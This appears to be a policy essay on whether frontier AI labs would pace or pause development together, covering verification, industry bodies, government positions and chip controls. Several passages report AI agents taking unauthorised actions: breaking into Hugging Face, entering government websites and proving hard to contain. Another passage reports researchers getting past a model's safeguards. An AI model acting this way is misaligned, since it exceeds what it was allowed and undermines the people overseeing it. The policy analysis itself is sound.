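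Amodei has made it harder to tell what he would want if everyone took part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. A verified worldwide pause would remove only the first reason. Yet in June Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did.

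In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included all the relevant parties would be desirable. If Amodei thinks it would not, the behaviour of rivals is not his main objection to a pause. He could reply that he supports pacing, under which training and progress continue more slowly. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic would decide when it applied.

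The value of 0 for slowing alone is also open to dispute. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) argued that "safety is the product", because OpenAI would not last long if it sold unreliable models. If this raises the value of slowing alone from 0 to 1, the confidence a lab needs that its rival will slow falls from two-thirds to one-half in the first game. If the value is 2 or more, the lab should slow whatever its rival does.

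*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* similarly objects that the usual case against pausing alone ignores many of a pause's effects. A pause might persuade legislators that the danger was real, or lead staff at other labs to demand one too. Amodei's own theory of how Anthropic improves the industry also suggests that one lab can influence others. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he has found that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Adopting a safety practice is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so his experience does not prove that rivals would copy a pause. But it weakens the claim that a lab's restraint only puts a rival in front.

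### Waiting for every rival

Each additional rival makes a strict condition harder to meet. Suppose a lab will slow down only if six others all do, and each of the six is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the rest. The chance that all six do is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. For that chance to reach two-thirds, each would have to be more than 93% likely to slow down.

A condition that allows one holdout is far easier to satisfy. With the same six rivals, at least five join 89% of the time. But the holdout might be the second-best lab in the world. Anthropic's condition in June was worded so loosely that whether it allows a holdout could decide whether the company ever has to act.

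Real companies would not decide independently. A law that covered every American lab could bring most of them in at once, and a lab that saw four rivals join might find it easier to join too. But if Meta refused, xAI would have a better excuse to refuse, and each refusal would weaken the case for the other labs to join.

Under the September plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), labs in democratic countries could agree on limits before their governments reached an understanding with authoritarian ones. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. That condition would limit how far the labs slowed, even if the first agreement covered only those in democratic countries.

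### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow down would need checks on large computing clusters, the training runs inside them, and what labs do with their models before release.

Clusters are the easiest to find. Frontier training uses huge numbers of specialised chips, which draw a lot of electricity and need cooling, so inspectors could look for them through chip sales, power use and satellite pictures. But a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether the chips are training a new model or only answering customers' questions.

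PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* cites the industry analyst Rob Enderle, who thought a global pause would be "practically impossible" to enforce. One difficulty is that computing power is spread across private data centres and open-source communities. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers small projects, but a less serious one for a rule limited to the largest training runs.

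Inspectors need information from the chips or the lab to see what a known cluster is doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing. The lab would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would later check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records.

A small random sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden training run. If the run used 5% of the chips in a cluster and left evidence on each of them, inspectors who examined 100 of the cluster's chips at random would miss it less than 1% of the time. But inspectors can't sample a cluster they don't know exists, so Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply of chips.

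Internal use is the hardest to check, and it has become the most important because AI now does much of the work of building AI. In reinforcement learning, a model trains by practising tasks and receiving scores, and it spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were might not be able to tell this training from customer use.

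An inspector would need detailed knowledge of Anthropic's work to verify its newest promise. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The inspector would have to know when training ended, whether the model counted as an advance, and what each research team used it for during those 14 days. Research that improves safety can also make models more capable, so the inspector would also have to judge the purpose of the work.

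The most thorough recent survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. But many of the technologies involved did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined cheat. Outsiders can now find most large data centres and question lab staff, but they cannot yet prove from a distance what a lab is training.

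For now, the labs' main answer is to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic promised in September to do so, and Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise to slow verifiable. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. Altman replied on 12 September, the day the essay appeared, that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. OpenAI matched a rival's unilateral commitment within hours, which is some evidence for Amodei's theory about setting an example.

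By November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, but thezvi concluded that neither lab was giving them everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, an evaluator inside Anthropic could reassure OpenAI about Anthropic but couldn't tell either lab anything about DeepSeek.

### The Frontier Model Forum

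OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft already share one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded in 2023. It lists work on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, security and safety frameworks, as well as a fund for safety research and a system for sharing information. It lists no programme on the pace of development.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three labs had begun sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese competitors that violated the labs' terms of service by training on their models' outputs.

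Competing labs can evidently share sensitive information quickly when they want to. But this cooperation requires little trust, since each lab gains from catching people who copy its models and none has to give up a product or a lead. It is also directed at Chinese developers, who would have to join any worldwide slowdown. The labs may be right to defend their models, but this cooperation does not build the relationship with Chinese companies that their own condition requires.

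### The planned Standards Authority

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is at an earlier stage but would do more. Citing people familiar with the plan, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

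The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the kind Demis Hassabis proposed in July. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The lack of a government supervisor is therefore not proof that the labs wanted to escape one.

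The table sets out the plan as it stood in late September.

| | What the reports described | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Who else could join, and on what terms |
| Work | Standards for testing before release, for incident reports and for accrediting auditors; spelling out how labs should carry out their existing promises | Whether it would test models itself |
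| Powers | None specified | How it would enforce its standards |
| Funding | None specified | Who would pay |
| Government | No oversight | How it would divide testing with the Commerce Department's centre |
| Leadership | Several well-known candidates | Who would accept |

The candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. For scientific advisers, the working group considered Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that some people on the list had not yet been contacted.

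None of the reported functions includes slowing development, although Hassabis's July plan would have allowed the body it proposed to coordinate a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the planners had not specified any enforcement powers. A member that disliked a ruling could presumably resign. In the game, the authority might raise the chance of detecting a lab that broke its promises, but F would be little more than embarrassment unless members or governments agreed to punish the lab. The labs might also need protection from antitrust law before they could agree to limit their own progress.

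Gaps in membership also make this condition harder to meet. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta would face less scrutiny, but could also have no part in writing the rules. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to new competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one to be seen responding.

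Five days after the report appeared, the White House accord brought Meta, xAI and Nvidia into a separate effort to write shared standards. The accord could widen the planned authority's membership, but it could also give reluctant companies another place to negotiate, with weaker rules and no slowdown on the agenda.

### The legislators' proposal

On 4 September, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, called for the labs to agree on pacing through a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The labs would negotiate it jointly and immediately, and third parties would verify compliance until safety research caught up. Wiener's office lists two more state senators, Andrew Gounardes and Mary Edly-Allen, among the signatories in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety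 Pact*. The letter presented the pact as a stopgap, not a "replacement for robust actions" by governments, as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

This closely fits the problem the labs describe. In a joint negotiation, each lab would learn what the others intended, and independent checks would make cheating riskier. The legislators' announcement did not set a speed limit or a penalty, or name the verifiers, so the labs would have had to settle the most contentious points themselves. It also did not specify what should happen if one of them refused.

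No lab seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the framework. Anthropic came closest to answering on 10 September, when a spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releasing new tools. The Straits Times reported the statement in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, an article about a different set of demands. The pace of release is also a narrower subject than the pace of development.

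A lab that says it would slow down if its rivals did has an obvious reason to welcome an invitation to negotiate a joint slowdown. It is hard to blame the labs for not signing a pact within days, but such a lab could have accepted the principle while arguing about the terms.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI gave the fullest account of its first slowdown on 18 August, a month after it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes the company's explanation that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it studied smaller ones. Altman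 said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026) reports that much of the work on Astra had stopped and that, given this evidence, the company's rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI therefore applied its framework to an important product.

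The slowdown also created a continuing need for more computing power. OpenAI was building a system to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model, and it estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models.

But the pause was short, and outsiders could not check it. By 4 September, 17 days after the announcement, OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level. It had evidently decided that its safeguards were now good enough, but it made that decision itself. Altman said the pause would affect later releases rather than the next one, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The same article reports that online commenters suspected labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone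 badly. Outsiders would not be able to tell such a failure from a real safety pause.

That suspicion applies less easily to what OpenAI did next. In the week before 28 September, it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a model that is ready for sale costs more than postponing an experiment. But the announcement came a day before the AI industry met President Trump about safety, so OpenAI also had a reason to appear responsible.

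### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first pause resembled OpenAI's. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in July. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

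The two companies' pauses probably overlapped. Anthropic revealed its pause only at the start of September, so OpenAI could not have taken it into account unless the companies had talked privately. For a few weeks, the two leading labs may each have met part of the other's condition without knowing it. They would have known if they had shared an arrangement for reporting pauses, which would be much easier to set up than a treaty.

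Anthropic's second slowdown is better evidence because no accident forced it. Amodei disclosed in his November essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Anthropic wanted more time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, Anthropic would have given up nearly half of it.

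This fits poorly with Anthropic's argument in June against pausing alone. Amodei can answer that a delay is not a pause, and that Anthropic would still be competitive after six weeks. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the condition a matter of degree. Anthropic is apparently willing to slow down alone for weeks, and needs its rivals to join only if the slowdown lasts long enough for it to lose the lead.

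The 14-day waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during it, and the company describes the rule as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it wholly inadequate. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a decisive level of capability, so the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. Still, the rule applies to the use of AI in building AI, which very few of the labs' promises cover, and a later agreement could lengthen the period without creating a new kind of limit.

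Grande (2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, the leaders of both companies cited their pauses in testing and releasing models as they asked for stricter rules. The pauses make those requests more believable. They also show that a lab can withhold a model or stop a run when it wants to, so the remaining obstacle to a stop order is the lab's consent rather than technical difficulty. But each company chose when to stop and when to restart. An international body would have to order a stop when the lab felt ready to continue, and neither company has yet stopped under those conditions.

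### Fears among the staff

Many of the labs' employees doubt that such short pauses are enough. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

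OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An agreement would therefore need more than a count of releases to show that rivals had slowed. If labs stopped releasing their best models but used them to design the next ones, the public would see fewer new products while the race continued, perhaps faster than before.

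The report relies on what employees told journalists, and outsiders cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree. Still, employees know which training runs have stopped, and at present they may be the only people who could warn a rival or a regulator that a lab had not really paused. A lab that seriously wanted a verified slowdown could give its staff a protected way to report to outside inspectors without waiting for any other company.

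## Whether governments would let the labs join

A frontier lab would need its home government's permission to show its models to international inspectors. The most capable labs are nearly all American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments could keep most of them out of an international body or push them into one.

### The American position

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, contrasts him with the leaders of the South Korean and British delegations, who called for formal limits on military AI at the same meeting.

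Kratsios repeated the point at the Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, as quoted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected that bureaucracies would hold back the spread of AI, and he defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, according to the official summary, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He then offered other countries American technology and a new World Bank fund to help them pay for AI. The United States therefore has a commercial as well as a political reason to oppose a global regulator.

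Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Arab News. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards. Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to limit cooperation to sharing good practice.

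The Trump administration's opposition to central control of AI is settled policy, and no American lab could expect its government to sign a treaty that let foreign officials stop a training run. But Kratsios accepted that governments could compare methods, and the administration has supported technical standards for AI agents. It might also accept a forum led by the United States, like the one Altman proposed in July, if the forum could not overrule Washington. The policy could change when Trump's term ends in January 2029, although Amodei thinks the danger may arrive sooner.

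### What the Carolina Principles ask for

The administration took its case to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, when ministers met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September 2026. An unnamed White House official had said beforehand that the US would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). All the members, including China and Russia, then endorsed a non-binding document. A Bloomberg report summarised it as telling countries to avoid creating new regulators (*US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, Business Standard).

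The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) does not mention new regulators. It calls on governments to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", and to aim any new regulation at problems that existing law cannot deal with. It also calls on them to consider the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. The ministers called for voluntary international cooperation and for members to "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions.

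A government could endorse all of these principles and still help found an international AI body, as long as membership was voluntary. It could even argue that recursive self-improvement is the kind of new problem that existing law does not cover. The principles are therefore weak evidence that the other members share the American position. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks at the Security Council three weeks after his government endorsed the principles. An official could still use them to argue against a binding body. G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally in Florida in December.

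The labs' leaders did not use the meeting to argue for an international authority. Business Standard reports that Altman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia all backed the administration's call for faster adoption and hands-off rules. Hassabis did ask the ministers to set up safety tests, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. The American government is the main obstacle to the body Altman has described, and he had its commerce secretary and chief technology adviser in front of him. He could say that he wants light rules for today's products and strict ones for superintelligence, as OpenAI's founders did in 2023, but a lab that wants the American government to change its position has to argue for strict rules at meetings like this one, as well as at the UN.

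### The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can do more than decline to sign a treaty. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access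 to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same things. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic, saying it had resisted fixing the problem when officials asked and had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

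The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to give Fable "alignment" with American interests.

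This is the best evidence so far of how a lab behaves when an outsider tells it to stop and it would rather continue. Anthropic complied that evening, though it thought the order was a mistake and said the same standard would halt almost every new model in the industry. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. So a lab will obey a stop order it disagrees with when refusal could be a crime. An international body could expect the same only if member states wrote similar penalties into their own law. The order also concerned sales, and did not require Anthropic to stop training or using the models in research, except that the company's foreign staff lost access.

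The order's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated sending requests to a model over the internet as an export, but it had concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but because the controls ended so quickly, a court may never rule on their legality.

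### What the order means for foreign inspectors

An inspector from an international body would usually be a foreign person. Britain's AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release without needing an American licence, but from the evening of 12 June it would have needed one to query the model at all. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so bringing inspectors to San Francisco would not have removed the need for a licence. It would also have applied to any foreign citizens among the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic later offered desks and laptops.

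If the US government issued a similar order today, forbidding access that the European Union's AI Office had demanded under its new powers, a lab would have to break either European or American law. It would probably pay the European fine, since the American penalties include prison. An AI treaty would therefore need to oblige each member to license inspectors in advance, much as the United States has agreed to admit IAEA inspectors to its civilian nuclear plants.

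Washington has also influenced access without issuing orders. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed official approval to add partners to the programmes through which they share their strongest cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. A company is formally free to refuse such requests, but after 12 June it would have to consider the possible consequences of refusing.

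Britain, a close American ally, has had early access to American models, but in September the White House reportedly asked for new models to be held back from the British until American tests were done. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the first Mythos model, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 16 June, four days after the export order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ITPro reports that a senior American official later defended the September request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

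British testers had resumed work by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the American government. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

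The United States will apparently let a friendly government test American models, provided its own officials test them first. That could be enough for an international body that publishes assessments, but it would not be enough for one that decides whether a release goes ahead, because that body might still be waiting for the models when its decision was due. It is also unclear whether the United States would give the same access to a body with Chinese inspectors.

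### What China wants

China speaks much more warmly about international governance. Its best-known proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. Beijing presented it as a way to coordinate countries' rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. Beijing did not propose giving it the power to inspect labs or stop their work, so it would constrain companies less than what OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

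In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, gave a more detailed account of what Chinese experts have in mind. It recommended that countries coordinate their safety tests so that each could understand and review the others' results. It also recommended that countries check whether developers kept their safety commitments, report incidents to each other and respond together. For dangers that would be hard to reverse, it recommended that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down.

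The study's contributors include experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. Their participation shows that staff at these companies will work with foreigners on verification, which earlier Chinese commitments did not cover. But the study does not represent their employers' positions, and it excludes military uses of AI. It also does not recommend giving an international body the power to slow AI development.

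The study found that countries are badly prepared for the cooperation it recommends. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An international body that depended on national reports would receive few at first.

The Chinese government also distrusts American safety measures. Just before the G20 meeting, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. Chinese officials who hold this view would hesitate to admit inspectors from an American-led body. The American government would be at least as unwilling to let its labs answer to an organisation based in Shanghai.

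Before President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a modest form of cooperation, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. In public, Trump promised important discussions on AI, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Neither statement announced the notification system.

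If the governments do set up such a channel, it will need the labs, because only they can see most incidents when they happen. Even they can miss one, as OpenAI at first missed the break-in at Hugging Face. For the channel to be useful, each government would have to require its own developers to report incidents. That would bring the labs into an international information-sharing arrangement without a treaty or their consent.

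### The bodies open to companies now

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which has any power over a lab. One is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the opportunities and risks of AI. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres asks member states to nominate candidates. Companies have no seats, but they can give the panel evidence, which is important because much of what is known about the strongest models is known only inside the labs. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the dangers were "real and imminent".

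The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where states discuss rules. The Assembly planned sessions for 2026 and 2027. Guterres invited "stakeholders" as well as governments, so companies can speak but not vote. Both bodies belong on the lowest step of the ladder, so a lab's attendance would be weak evidence of whether it would accept inspection.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of government testing institutes. The group included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the institutes to share data and agree on the best way to run each test, which would gradually produce an international standard. Companies are not members, but they take part by giving individual institutes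 access to their models. Belfield thought they would welcome common methods because otherwise they might have to repeat the same tests in several countries.

The network may be the most practical place for a lab to start, since it builds on testing that already happens. But a lab's access to foreign institutes now depends on the White House, and the American institute has become less open. Gizmodo reported in June, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that it was uncertain whether the Commerce Department's testing centre could still share its findings with the public. If it cannot, it may not be free to share them with other governments either.

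Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its position has been steady. In 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, warned the Security Council that superintelligence was on the horizon (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). A year later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. The government hopes to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", as The National calls it, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the Florida summit in December.

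Unlike the G20, a coalition of willing states could begin without American or Chinese agreement, but it would have limited power over the leading labs. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The coalition's members could require labs to pass shared tests before entering their markets, as the European Union can already do alone. Without such a requirement, the coalition would depend on cooperation that the US government could withdraw at any time.

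Companies have willingly attended the less demanding events around this effort. In early December, representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles launched a set of industry-backed AI principles. The principles state that developers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their drafters did not intend them to shape regulation. Their best-known supporter was Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now plans to spend more time on policy. Burnham's coalition would be a better test of the companies if it asked them to give up something they want to keep.

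### Using chips to make states and labs take part

Governments could make the labs join an international body, because every frontier lab needs a steady supply of the most advanced chips and a few countries control that supply. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed using this control to enforce international rules.

His plan has three layers. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, developers might also need a regulator's approval before starting a run. An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that each country's rules met them. Finally, under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries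 the agency had certified.

The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear material that states can export to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. A lab would have little say, because if its country wanted chips, the government would have to regulate the lab well enough for the country to be certified. Belfield suggests that governments could apply the same pressure at home by letting only companies that accept oversight build up the huge clusters that frontier training requires.

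Chips suit this purpose because they become outdated quickly. If each new generation arrived two years after the last and was twice as fast, a country cut off today would have chips half as fast as the newest ones after two years, and a quarter as fast after four. It could still run many useful systems, but would find it increasingly hard to train a frontier model. The supply is also easy to monitor. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

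The first practical step would be to give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies could support a basic register: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then visit a random sample of owners to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Inspectors might be able to check the location of later chips remotely by sending each one a coded message and timing the response. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so secretly moving a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away would add at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. Chips could also be designed to slow down or stop working unless they regularly received a signed permit.

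One objection Belfield discusses is that a ban gives countries a reason to smuggle chips, build their own or learn to train models with fewer. He answered in 2024 that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling seemed fairly small-scale, and that China was years or decades from making such chips without foreign help. That answer is weaker now that Moonshot has produced Kimi K3 despite the controls, perhaps partly by distillation, which chip controls do not prevent. Belfield also acknowledged that his plan would make much less sense if frontier training stopped depending on ever more computing power.

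Another objection is fairness. Many countries resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets a few states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest, and a chip agreement might create a similar division. Belfield expects that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips but had no strong rules for frontier AI when he wrote, could object if members restricted their supply. The agency could reduce the resentment by applying the same standard to everyone and sharing the benefits of AI with countries that met it, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy. But few countries would believe the standard was neutral if the countries that sold the chips had written it.

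China is the largest difficulty. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the two powers and fears of spying. Chinese labs would then remain outside it, and the American labs' condition that their rivals slow down too would still be unmet. He argues that his plan would nevertheless be less harsh on China than the current controls, because China could gain access to chips by accepting verification. That is a real incentive, but the American government would have to offer it, and Lutnick said in September that he saw no reason to ease the chip restrictions.

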